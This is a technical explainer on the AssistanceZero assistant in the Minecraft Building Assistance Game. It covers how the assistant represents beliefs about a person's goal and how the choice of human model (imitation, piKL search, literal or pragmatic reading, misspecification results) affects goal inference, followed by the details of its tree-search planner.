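where $\theta_i$ is the block type that the goal has at location $i$. The body of the network still looks at locations together. Each of its convolutional layers combines information from a 5 × 5 × 5 neighbourhood, so a block that the person places in one corner can change the probabilities along the wall. Only the final output treats the locations as independent.

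Another option is to keep a few hundred complete candidate houses, called particles, and weight each by how well it explains the person's actions so far. Each particle is a whole house, so it preserves the relationships between blocks. POMCP, an earlier tree-search method that Laidlaw and colleagues compare with their own, also represents its belief with samples. But there are so many possible houses that none of the candidates may be close to the right one, and a few surprising actions can make them all look implausible. A generative network like the one in *Scaffold Diffusion* might supply new candidates, but it would have to account for the person's actions and run fast enough for the planner to use it.

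A designer could also train a network to compress each house into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and to reconstruct the house from it. The assistant would then hold a belief over latent vectors. This form can capture relationships compactly. For example, a single number might switch the whole house from stone to wood. But a reader can't interpret the numbers until the network has turned them back into houses, which is a serious drawback in a hybrid agent, whose belief is meant to be readable. The belief also excludes any house that the network cannot reconstruct.

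The per-location form looks like the sensible choice for MBAG. It is easy to read and train, and what it leaves out matters less than one might expect because of how the reward works.

### A wall that is all stone or all wood

The table compares a belief over whole walls with the per-location form. In this example, the goal is a wall of four blocks that is either all stone or all wood, with equal probability, and all four locations are still empty.

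| | Belief over whole walls | Separate probabilities per location |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that any one block should be stone | 50% | 50% |
| Expected reward of placing one stone block | 0 | 0 |
| Expected total reward of placing four stone blocks | 0 | 0 |
| Probability that all four should be stone | 50% | 6.25% |
| Probability that the wall mixes stone and wood | 0% | 87.5% |
| Probability that the second block is stone if the first is | 100% | 50% |

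The expected rewards agree because MBAG scores each block separately. In principle, the planner has to average the reward over all $10^{400}$ goals. But every goal with the same block at location $i$ gives the same reward for a placement there, so the planner needs only the probabilities at that location. For placing type $k$ in an empty space, the average reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \hat{p}_i(k) - (1 - \hat{p}_i(k)) = 2\hat{p}_i(k) - 1$$

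If stone were 70% likely, the expected reward for placing it would be +0.4, however that block relates to its neighbours. The assistant should place a block only when it is more than 50% sure of the type.

This agreement would not hold under a different reward. Suppose the players earn a reward only if the entire wall is right, much as a program may be useful only if it passes all its tests. Placing four stone blocks would then succeed half the time, but the chance calculated from the per-location belief would be one in sixteen. A form of belief that works well for block houses could therefore lead an assistant to badly underestimate a good plan's chance of success in coding, one of the applications Laidlaw and colleagues have in mind.

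Even in MBAG, a belief that loses the link between blocks can make the assistant undervalue waiting. Suppose the person is about to place the first of four blocks. After seeing whether it is stone or wood, the assistant can place the other three correctly and earn +3. If its belief about those three stayed at 50%, it would still expect a reward of 0 for placing them and would see no benefit in waiting.

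No single output of the network contains the link between the blocks, but AssistanceZero can recover it by running the network again. When the planner simulates the person placing stone, it adds that action to the history and feeds the longer history to the network. A network that has learned how walls work should now give a probability close to 100% for stone at the other three locations. In the branch where she places wood, it should do the same for wood. Both branches lead to +3, so the planner can calculate that waiting is worthwhile.

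The planner also needs the updated belief to score the person's own move. She knows the goal, so a stone block she places is almost certainly right. The old belief would give the block an expected reward of 0, whereas the updated belief gives it nearly +1. Laidlaw and colleagues use the updated belief for her part of the reward and the old one for the assistant's part, since the assistant's choice reveals nothing about the goal.

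This works only if the network has learned the link from its training games and the planner's search reaches the informative action. In the evaluations, the planner ran only 20 simulations per move. This also doesn't make the belief easier to read. Someone who sees 50% stone at four locations in the output can't tell whether the wall is all one unknown material or could be any mixture. To find out, they would have to give the network an invented history in which the first block is stone and check whether the other probabilities change.

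### The training houses become the prior

The goal-prediction head learns from simulated games, each labelled with the house that the simulated human was trying to build. Recordings of real people show their actions but not their goals, so they can be labelled this way only if people state their goals in advance or the researcher assumes that they wanted whatever they ended up with.

MBAG already makes that last assumption by treating the finished CraftAssist houses as goals. The houses are what crowd workers managed to build in half an hour, which may differ from what they would have liked to build.

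If training went perfectly and covered the whole goal distribution, the head would output the per-location probabilities of the exact posterior. This posterior assumes a prior that matches the goal distribution and a human who behaves like the simulated one. Nobody writes the prior down explicitly; it depends on what the crowd workers built, how the researchers reduced hundreds of materials to ten, and which houses were small enough to shrink. If most stone houses in the training set had wooden roofs, the assistant would tend to start wooden roofs on stone houses, and a person who wanted a stone roof would have to correct it.

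The belief also depends on how the network generalizes. AssistanceZero helps people build houses it has never seen, although a prior confined to the training houses would rule those houses out. The network must therefore assign some probability to similar houses, and the designer can't directly control what counts as similar. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, and they had to add a penalty to training to limit this.

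Testing on unseen houses is a reasonable way to check that the network hasn't just memorised its training set, but it doesn't test the prior well, because the test houses come from the same crowd workers and were simplified in the same way. An assistant could score well on them and still have the wrong expectations about what its users want to build.

### When the person wants something else

Some goals fit MBAG's grid but look nothing like the training houses. A person might want a checkerboard wall of stone and wood, for example. The head can represent this goal because its probabilities come from a softmax, a function that never gives any block type a probability of exactly zero. In exact inference, a goal with a non-zero prior can always gain probability as evidence for it accumulates. This isn't guaranteed with a neural network, which may keep predicting a plain wall however many alternating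 blocks the person places.

The assistant's ability to learn from corrections could even make things worse. When the wall was too tall, the person wanted the rest of the row cleared. But if she breaks a stone block because she wants wood in every second position, an assistant that clears the whole row undoes her work. She can still finish the wall herself, but she may need more actions than if she had worked alone.

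Other goals don't fit the grid at all. Suppose the person wants a copper roof, but copper is not among the ten types. The probabilities at each location must sum to one over the listed types, so none can go to "something else", and the belief can put a very high probability on the wrong material. She can't correct this by placing copper herself, because her actions in MBAG use the same ten types.

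Or suppose she wants to build the roof herself because she enjoys it. She breaks the roof blocks the assistant placed, even though they match the blueprint. Within MBAG's goal space, that is evidence that the blocks were wrong, so the assistant may conclude that the house has no roof there and stop. That is what she wants, but when she starts on the roof, her own blocks become evidence that the roof belongs there, which gives the assistant a reason to join in again. No amount of evidence will lead it to the right explanation, because that explanation is outside the goal space. Someone who changes her mind halfway through poses a related problem, since the goal never changes during a training game.

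AssistanceZero also predicts the person's next action, and someone with a goal outside the training distribution will often take actions to which it assigned low probability. A designer could treat a long run of such actions as a warning sign and have the assistant stop building, similar to the test for missing features that Milli and colleagues proposed. This check would also stop the assistant when a person builds an ordinary house in an unusual order, so it cannot distinguish a bad goal space from a bad human model. It would also miss a person who acts normally for unusual reasons.

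Milli and colleagues advise including too many features rather than too few, which suggests making the goal space larger. But with 253 block types in MBAG, the head would need 278,300 probabilities instead of 11,000, and players would also have 278,300 possible placements. The designer would also need enough training houses with the rarer materials for the network to learn when to use the extra outputs.

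*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues for giving up the fixed goal space because existing assistance games can't represent the open-ended, changing preferences that people bring to assistants built on large language models. It proposes "open-universe" assistance games, which borrow from a type of POMDP with an unknown number of objects. In the paper's shopping example, an ordinary POMDP requires the designer to list in advance every item the store might stock, and the open-universe version removes that requirement. Leaving the set of goals open in the same way would help the person with the copper roof. But the designer could no longer train a fixed set of outputs as in MBAG, and a probability of 70% is harder to interpret when the list of alternatives is still growing.

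For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest collecting a large set of written task descriptions, prompting one language model to act as a person with a given task, and having another judge whether the assistant completed it. Written descriptions can express far more than a grid of blocks, and every simulated conversation would come labeled with the person's task. The collection of tasks would still serve as the prior, though, and the assistant would earn no reward in training for satisfying a wish that the descriptions leave out, such as wanting to do part of the work oneself.

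## Choosing the model of the human

An action is evidence about the goal only under some human model, as the pane of glass in the cottage-and-tower example showed. Suppose a builder walks past a gap in a wall without filling it. If the human model describes efficient builders, the gap is probably meant to be a window, because an efficient builder would have filled an unwanted gap while standing next to it. Real people overlook gaps or leave them for later, so under a more realistic model the same walk is weak evidence for a window.

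In AssistanceZero, the human model plays the person in the training games. The network learns from these games to infer the person's goal and predict their next action, so a bad human model makes both the goal belief and the division of work worse. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models for MBAG.

### Eight simulated builders

Two of the models are reward-based. They assume people act more or less optimally, and they were trained without recordings of people. For the first, the researchers used PPO to train a network to build houses alone with the blueprint in view, and added a bonus for randomness so that it would approximate the Boltzmann model of noisy choice. They trained the second with AlphaZero, the game-playing algorithm that AssistanceZero extends.

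Three more models use behaviour cloning (BC), which trains a network to predict what a person did in each situation. The data came from 18 games played by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. In each game, the person was assigned a house from the training set to build. In half of the games the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the blueprint. The two could watch each other's actions but had no other way to communicate. One BC model learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from all 18.

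If the researcher assigns the houses, she already knows each person's goal and only has to learn how that person acts. She then doesn't have to infer both from the same behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both. The drawback of assigning houses is that someone copying a blueprint never changes her mind, and may build differently from someone with her own house in mind.

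Eighteen games are very little data for a neural network, so the researchers had to limit overfitting. They shuffled the block types, so that a stone house could also serve as a wooden one, and switched off random parts of the network during training. They also gave the network a memory and the person's previous action as input. Removing any one of these measures made its predictions worse.

A human model with memory departs from the formal assistance game, in which the human's policy depends only on the current state and the goal. Bayes' rule still applies if the likelihood is conditioned on the history, but the hidden state of the assistance POMDP then has to include whatever the person remembers. Memory also lets one network represent several kinds of people, because a player's early moves show how skilled she is.

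### Adding search to imitation

The BC models build too slowly. After 10 minutes, the best ones had completed about 40% of the house, while real people had completed 80%. A small mistake puts the simulated builder in a situation that no real player was in, where its next prediction is likely to be worse, so the errors accumulate.

The last three models address this with piKL, a method from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. It runs a tree search that starts from the imitation model's suggestions. At each step of a simulated future, the search tries the action with the highest value of

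$$Q(s,a) + c\,\tau(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the estimated future reward, $\tau$ is the probability that the imitation model gives to the action, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried that action. The search constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms, so the simulated person acts much like the imitation model when $c$ is large and pursues reward when it is small.

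Jacob and colleagues explain that a search of this kind approximately solves a simpler problem, which is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$$

The second term penalizes departures from the imitation model. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much two probability distributions differ. For a fixed number of simulations, the weight $\lambda$ rises with $c$.

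Suppose people take a habitual action 80% of the time and an action worth 1 more point the other 20%. With $\lambda = 10$, the simulated person still takes the habitual action 78% of the time. This falls to 55% with $\lambda = 1$ and to 8% with $\lambda = 0.1$.

Laidlaw and colleagues scored all eight models on how well they predicted real players and how fast they built. They measured prediction by cross-entropy (lower is better), which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the action the person took.

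| Human model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with assistant | House built after 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| BC, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| BC, assisted games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| BC, combined | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
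| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, combined | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

A cross-entropy of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15% for the action the person took, and 6.85 to about 0.1%. PPO's 12.23 corresponds to about 1 in 200,000, which is worse than guessing uniformly among all 12,107 actions, which would score 9.4. PPO scores so badly because it concentrates its probability on efficient building actions, and people don't build efficiently.

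The combined piKL model predicts almost as well as the best BC model and builds at close to human speed. Both results depend on the search constant, which Laidlaw and colleagues set to 30. With a constant of 10, the simulated person had built 60% of the house after five minutes, well ahead of real people, and the solo cross-entropy rose to 2.28. With a constant of 50, the cross-entropy fell to 1.91, but the simulated person had built only 36% of the house in the same time.

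In chess and Go, search improved the prediction of human moves as well as skill. Jacob and colleagues started with a network trained to imitate chess players rated about 1900, which predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. Adding a moderate amount of search raised this to 54.3%, but accuracy fell to 52.4% when the search was allowed to stray further from the imitation network. With some settings, the network with search predicted moves better than the raw network and also beat it in over 90% of games.

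In MBAG, by contrast, all three piKL models predict slightly worse than the BC models they start from. One likely reason is that the search assumes the other player will do nothing. The gap between each piKL model and its BC model is about two to three times as large in the assisted games, where this assumption is false.

Search also gives zero probability to any action it never tries. If a real person took such an action, the cross-entropy would be infinite, and exact inference would permanently rule out her true goal. The researchers therefore used an approximation that gives every action nonzero probability, both to score the piKL models and to train assistants with them.

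### Which models train useful assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained one AssistanceZero assistant with each human model and tested it for 100 games with each of the other human models. The assistants trained with piKL models did best, with more of the house finished and fewer actions needed from the simulated person. Those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero builders did worst. The researchers chose the combined piKL model for their remaining experiments.

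Six of the eight test partners come from the same 18 games, so the comparison isn't fully independent. An assistant trained with a piKL model is tested mostly with partners similar to the one it trained with, while an assistant trained with the PPO builder is tested mostly with partners unlike its own. Only the assistant trained with the combined piKL model worked with real people, so the human study can't show whether another human model would have been better.

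A single search constant also gives the simulated person roughly one level of skill. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) instead represents players of different abilities by sampling the strength of the pull towards imitation from a range, and then trains a partner for that whole range. The same change would be easy to make in MBAG.

Cross-entropy is a poor guide for choosing an assistant's model of the human. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, point out that a model can predict people better and still lead to worse inferences about what they want. In an invented example of how this happens, a person walks left 81% of the time and right 9%, whatever her goal. She places a block of the material she wants 8% of the time and a block of the other material 2% of the time.

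- Model 1 gives 45% to each direction but gets the blocks right, at 8% and 2%. Its cross-entropy is 1.00.
- Model 2 gets the walking right but gives 5% to each material. Its cross-entropy is 0.69.

Model 2 predicts better, but an assistant that uses it learns nothing about her goal when she places a block. With Model 1, the assistant correctly treats a stone block as 4-to-1 evidence that she wants stone. Cross-entropy counts every action equally, and many of the players' actions in MBAG are just walking. The cross-evaluation is more informative because it scores the assistant that each human model produces.

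### Literal and pragmatic reading

Besides how a person builds, the human model has to describe whether she is trying to tell the assistant something. A literal assistant assumes she acts as if nobody were learning from her, while a pragmatic one assumes she chooses her actions partly to teach it.

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is fine but not whether walking on the grass is. It watches a person take the pavement. A literal robot assumes that she isn't teaching and that she would be equally likely to take either route if grass were allowed, so it lowers its probability that grass is allowed from 50% to one-third. A pragmatic robot assumes that she is teaching and would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so it concludes that grass is forbidden. If she wasn't teaching, that conclusion may be wrong.

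The piKL builder is largely literal because its search assumes an idle partner. It can teach only as much as the players it imitates did, and they had nobody to teach in half of their games. Laidlaw and colleagues report that their assistant shows some understanding of pragmatic communication, but its best-known behavior, clearing a whole row after the person breaks one block, doesn't require any. A literal assistant that expects walls to be level would also clear the row.

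### The ceiling on literal inference

Literal reading can leave a person unable to correct the assistant in time, as in the two-shape task in Lazarski and Fisac's *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. Each shape has four blocks, and two are already in place, one on top of the other. The "wide" shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the "tall" shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places one block, then the robot places the last one.

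Suppose the robot starts with probability $b$ for the wide shape and sees the person place a block at the side. If she wants the wide shape, that was her only correct move. If she wants the tall shape, both moves were correct, so a literal robot assumes that she would have chosen the side half the time. Bayes' rule then gives

$$b^+(\text{wide}) = \frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

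This inference ceiling already assumes a person who never makes mistakes, and any noise in the human model would weaken the evidence further. The robot places its block at the side only if it considers the wide shape more likely than not, which requires $2b/(1+b) > 1/2$, or $b > 1/3$. Starting from $b = 0.2$, she can raise the belief to at most 33%, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she starts on top instead, it puts its block at the side, which also completes the tall shape.

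The same thing happens whenever every correct move for the true goal is also correct for an alternative goal. If the true goal has $k$ correct moves and the alternative has $m$, one move can multiply the odds in favour of the true goal by at most $m/k$. If the two sets of moves are identical, the robot learns nothing.

In a longer task, this ceiling delays the assistant but need not make it fail. If the person could keep placing equally informative blocks, the odds would double each time, and a belief that started at 20% would pass 50% after the third block. In MBAG, she can also break blocks that the assistant got wrong. The ceiling matters most when the assistant can do something irreversible before she has had several turns.

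### How pragmatic reading removes the ceiling

The remedy of Lazarski and Fisac is for the robot to reason about a person who reasons about a literal robot. It works in four steps:

1. Model a person who works as if alone.
2. Model a literal robot that learns from this person and chooses its own moves with some noise.
3. Model a person who knows how the literal robot would respond and picks the move with the best joint result.
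4. Have the real robot interpret the user's moves as those of the person in step 3.

The table shows the two-shape game for $b = 0.2$ and a moderately noisy literal robot (Boltzmann parameter 1). Each correct block earns +1 and each incorrect block earns −1.

| Person's move | Literal robot's reply | Expected reward if she wants wide | Expected reward if she wants tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side 34%, top 66% | 0.68 | 1.32 |
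| Top | Side 88%, top 12% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Starting on top and starting at the side are equally good for building the tall shape, but someone who wants that shape now has a reason to start on top, because the literal robot is less likely to reply with the wrong block. Only someone who wants the wide shape would start at the side, so the pragmatic robot treats a block there as proof of that goal, whatever its prior, and builds the wide shape.

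The argument relies on the literal robot in step 2 making mistakes. With a Boltzmann parameter of 10, it almost never does, so starting on top is better by only about 0.0025 points. A perfectly rational person would still act on that difference, but a real person would hardly notice it. Lazarski and Fisac show that when the prior is below one-third, the person must become exponentially more rational as the imagined robot becomes less noisy. In practice, the method needs either a well-chosen amount of noise in the imagined robot or a user who has learned the convention.

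They prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for a class they call action-separable games. In these games, no move is a best teaching move for more than one goal, and the pair does as well with teaching as it would if the robot had known the goal all along. Checking these conditions and computing the solution takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

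MBAG cannot belong to this class. If every goal needs its own action, there can be no more goals than human actions, and MBAG has about $10^{400}$ goals and 12,107 actions. A house-building assistant would need to handle the case where one action points to several goals and the robot needs more steps to tell them apart, which Lazarski and Fisac leave to future work.

### When people are not teaching

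Pragmatic reading fails badly with someone who isn't trying to teach. In the two-shape game, suppose that 20% of people really do want the wide shape and that the robot knows this. These are the proportions of games that end with the right shape:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person who teaches | 80% | 100% |
| Person who acts as if alone | 80% | 60% |

The figure is 60% because half of the people who want the tall shape start at the side without meaning to signal anything, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wide shape.

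Milli and Dragan proved that this ordering holds for any game in which both players receive the same payoff. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a teacher, so it does at least as well with a teacher as the literal robot does. The literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who acts alone, and it is the best partner for someone who acts alone. Mistaking a teacher for someone who acts alone is therefore never worse than the opposite mistake.

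They also tested the two readings on data from 60 people who moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, where each colour was either safe or dangerous. Half just collected points. The others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would be paid for the learner's points too. The robot had to work out which of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was correct.

As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one when people were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan attribute this to people varying in how much they teach, which hurts the pragmatic robot more. Letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching did not help.

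Lazarski and Fisac reply that pragmatic robots respond more strongly to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome even if the human model is inaccurate. The two-shape game partly supports this. People who want the wide shape never get it from the literal robot, whatever they do. People who fail with the pragmatic robot can succeed next time by starting on top, but they have to discover this. On the first attempt, the pragmatic robot gives more people the right shape than the literal robot does only if over half of them are already teaching. Literal reading looks like the safer default for new users, provided they get enough turns to correct the assistant.

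### How much a wrong model matters

No human model will be exactly right, so a designer needs to know whether small errors in it lead to only small errors about the goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that they can lead to large ones. For any task with continuous actions and any set of observations, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close as desired to the assumed model in every state and under every reward, but whose true reward is far from the one the robot infers. They do this by changing the person's behaviour only in a tiny region around the actions the robot sees.

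Real people are unlikely to deviate in such an inconvenient way, and Hong and colleagues also give a condition that excludes it, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the probability of an action must have a single peak as the reward parameters vary, and must fall away from it at some minimum rate, $c$ (unrelated to the search constant). Under this condition, and if only one reward fits the data best,

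$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

where $\theta^*$ and $\pi^*$ are the true reward parameters and human policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed policy and $\tilde\theta$ is what the robot infers with it. A better human model then guarantees a smaller maximum error.

They also bound the divergence that results when the model has the wrong discount factor, but this bound can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, the bound is about 33. Even a model that picks among the five actions at random would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

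The experiments are more encouraging. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning the task, and in each case a more accurate model of the person led to a more accurate inferred reward. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position of the pad fell steadily as the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards a network trained to imitate these players. In these tests the robot had to infer only a single number, which is much simpler than inferring a house.

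*Human irrationality* (2021) compares robots that know what kind of irrationality a person has with robots that always assume the Boltzmann model, the usual default. Using the wrong model did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a person heads for a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a better one. The Boltzmann robot concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the better one.

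Skalse and Abate reach the most pessimistic conclusions. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they identify which departures from the standard human models lead to faulty inferences. Their 2024 paper measures the size of the error using a distance between reward functions that is zero when both rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if the set of possible rewards is broad enough, no human model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward can guarantee a small error, even when the observed behaviour differs only slightly from what the model predicts.

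When a person's preference is weak, a small error in the observed behaviour can reverse the preference an assistant infers. Under the Boltzmann model, a person who prefers A to B by 0.01 points chooses A 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point is enough.

A slightly wrong discount factor also removes the guarantee. Suppose a reward function gives 950 points for entering a room and takes away 1,000 for leaving it one step later. Someone with a discount factor of 0.95 values the later loss at exactly 950 points now, so she ignores the room. Someone with a factor of 0.94 values it at 940, so she enters for the net gain of 10 points. A robot that assumes 0.94 and sees the first person ignore the room will infer the wrong reward. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about how the world responds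 to actions. Misjudging the amount of noise in a Boltzmann model does not distort the inferred ranking once the robot has seen enough behaviour, but it does affect how fast a belief should change before then.

According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the standard model that assumes people are perfectly optimal tolerates no misspecification, while the standard Boltzmann model tolerates several kinds.

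The two groups disagree partly because they measure different things. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues compare reward parameters by squared distance. That distance can be tiny even between opposite rewards, if both are small. They also doubt that a single reward usually fits the data best, or that log-concavity is a safe assumption. Their own results cover the worst case over a very broad set of rewards, and they acknowledge that a narrower set might avoid some of the problems.

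MBAG has such a narrow set of goals. Every goal gives a reward of +1 or −1 per block, so a preference can't be arbitrarily weak, and no goal contains a room like the one above. This is some reason to expect an imperfect human model to do less damage there than the worst-case theorems allow. It also complicates the advice to enlarge the goal space to include what people really want, because each added goal is another that the assistant could mistake for the true one if its human model is slightly wrong.

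## Training the goal belief and planning with it

Once the designer has fixed the goal space, the reward and the human model, the assistant has to solve the resulting assistance POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues do this with AssistanceZero, which trains one network to estimate the goal belief and uses a tree search adapted from AlphaZero to plan.

### What AlphaZero is missing

AlphaZero learns board games by combining a network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the position's value. The search uses both to choose which lines of play to simulate, and it usually produces a better distribution over moves than the network's. As *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) explains, the algorithm stores the positions, moves, rewards and search results in a replay buffer.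 It then trains the network on samples from the buffer to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's and its value estimates closer to the returns, which improves the next search.

The search also needs a simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three places where AlphaZero relies on the rules of the game: computing the next position, listing the legal moves and recognising the end of the game. In MBAG, the designer can supply most of these rules, because the code already determines what happens when someone places a block. But the next state also depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on $\theta$, which the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict the person's actions and the goal, and uses the simulator to compute the effects of actions.

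PPO trains the whole network from one reward signal. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that this signal was too noisy, because the shared reward also reflects the person's actions and a sensible guess about the blueprint can still lose a point, so they did not rely on it alone. The goal-prediction head gets much better feedback, because its output can be compared with the correct block type at all 1,100 locations at every step of a training game.

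Pritz and Leung (2025), in *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, found a similar benefit without tree search. They first trained a model to estimate the hidden state and its uncertainty, then trained agents on the resulting beliefs. On their cooperative tasks, the agents learned faster and performed better in the end.

### The network

For each location, the network's input includes the current block type, which player is standing there, and which player last placed or broke a block there. The input also includes the players' inventories and the time. The body has six residual blocks, which apply the 5 × 5 × 5 convolutions and add the result to their input, and two LSTM (long short-term memory) blocks, which carry information from one step to the next. The LSTM keeps a separate memory at each location, and the body outputs 64 numbers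 per location. The heads therefore receive the game's history through a running memory, and the planner can add one imagined step to it without reprocessing the whole game.

| Head | What it outputs | How it computes this |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Probability of each assistant action | 28 numbers per location, then one softmax over all of them |
| Value | Expected future reward | Averages the body's output over all locations, then applies two ordinary layers |
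| Goal prediction | Probability of each block type at each location | 10 numbers per location, with a separate softmax at each |
| Human action | Probability of each human action | Same structure as the policy head |

The 28 numbers cover doing nothing, moving in any of six directions, breaking the block, placing any of ten types and giving any of ten types. Doing nothing and moving have no target location, so the network adds up their probabilities over all 1,100 locations. It then sets the probability of every impossible action to zero and rescales the rest.

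### One simulation

Each node in AssistanceZero's search tree is a history rather than a state, because two histories can lead to the same arrangement of blocks but imply different beliefs about the goal. Each branch is a pair of actions, one for each player. The planner starts at the real history, follows branches until it reaches a history that isn't in the tree yet, and adds it.

At each node on the way, the planner picks the assistant action with the highest score:

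$$Q(h,a^R) + c\,\pi^\phi(a^R \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a^R)}$$

This rule is the same as the one piKL uses for the simulated person, except that it uses the policy head's probability, $\pi^\phi$, instead of the imitation model's, and a constant of 1 instead of 30. $Q$ is the average return from earlier simulations that took this action at this node, and $N$ is the number of those simulations.

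Suppose there are three actions and the planner has visited the node 16 times, so the square root is 4:

| Action | $Q$ | Policy head | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.50 + 0.2 × 4/4 = 0.70 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.6 | 11 | 0.55 + 0.6 × 4/12 = 0.75 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.30 + 0.2 × 4/3 ≈ 0.57 |

The planner picks B. Each visit to B shrinks B's bonus, so if the three values of $Q$ stayed the same, the planner would pick B four times in a row and then switch to A.

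The planner rescales the values of $Q$ in this formula to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest returns seen at that node. Otherwise the bonus would have a large effect when only one block was at stake and almost none when twenty were. MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser and colleagues, uses the lowest and highest values in the whole tree instead. An untried action has no average of its own, so AssistanceZero gives it the average over all simulations from that node.

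MBAG also has so many possible placements that the planner chooses an action in two stages. It first picks a type of action, such as "place" or "move up", using totals over all actions of that type. If it picks "place" or "break", it applies the rule again to choose the exact action. Suppose the policy head gives 20% to doing nothing and spreads 60% evenly over 300 placements. Each placement gets only 0.2%, so in a single-stage search the bonus for doing nothing would start out 100 times as large as for any one placement. In the two-stage search, the bonus for "place" is based on the full 60%.

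Next, the planner needs a human action, which it samples from the human-action head. If the head is accurate, its probabilities are an average over goals:

$$\hat p^\phi(a^H \mid h) \approx \sum_\theta b(\theta \mid h)\, \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

In the example of a wall that is either all stone or all wood, the head should give equal probabilities to the person starting with stone and starting with wood. If the planner has chosen to wait and samples stone as the person's action, the simulator computes the new state, and the planner appends both actions and the new state to the history.

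The planner then expands the new node by running the network on this longer history. This produces all four outputs, including an updated goal belief. The planner uses that belief to estimate the reward for the step it has just simulated. If the belief now assigns a 98% probability to the wall being stone, the person's block has an expected reward of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. The assistant did nothing, so its part of the reward is 0.

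In the last stage, backup, the planner adds the discounted rewards along the path to the value head's estimate for the new node. Suppose this estimate is 2.7 for the three remaining blocks. With AssistanceZero's discount factor of 0.95, the return for waiting in this simulation is 0.96 + 0.95 × 2.7 ≈ 3.5. The planner averages this return into $Q$ for waiting. On longer paths, it does the same for each earlier action.

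Almost three-quarters of that return comes from the value head. Like the policy head, it takes the history as input, not the stated belief. The search uses the goal-prediction head only to compute the simulated rewards, and a search of 20 simulations can't look many steps ahead.

After the last simulation, the planner turns the visit counts into probabilities:

$$\pi^{\text{MCTS}}(a^R \mid h) \propto N(h, a^R)^{\tau}$$

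The exponent $\tau$ is 1.5, so frequently visited actions get a larger share of the probability than their share of the visits. Visit counts of 3, 11 and 2 become probabilities of about 12%, 82% and 6%. During training, the assistant samples its action from this distribution, and random (Dirichlet) noise in the policy head's output at the starting node makes the search try actions it would otherwise neglect. For testing, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* turns off the noise and has the assistant always take the most probable action.

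### A less noisy estimate of the reward

The most direct way to estimate the reward for a simulated step is to average it over the updated belief:

$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h')$$

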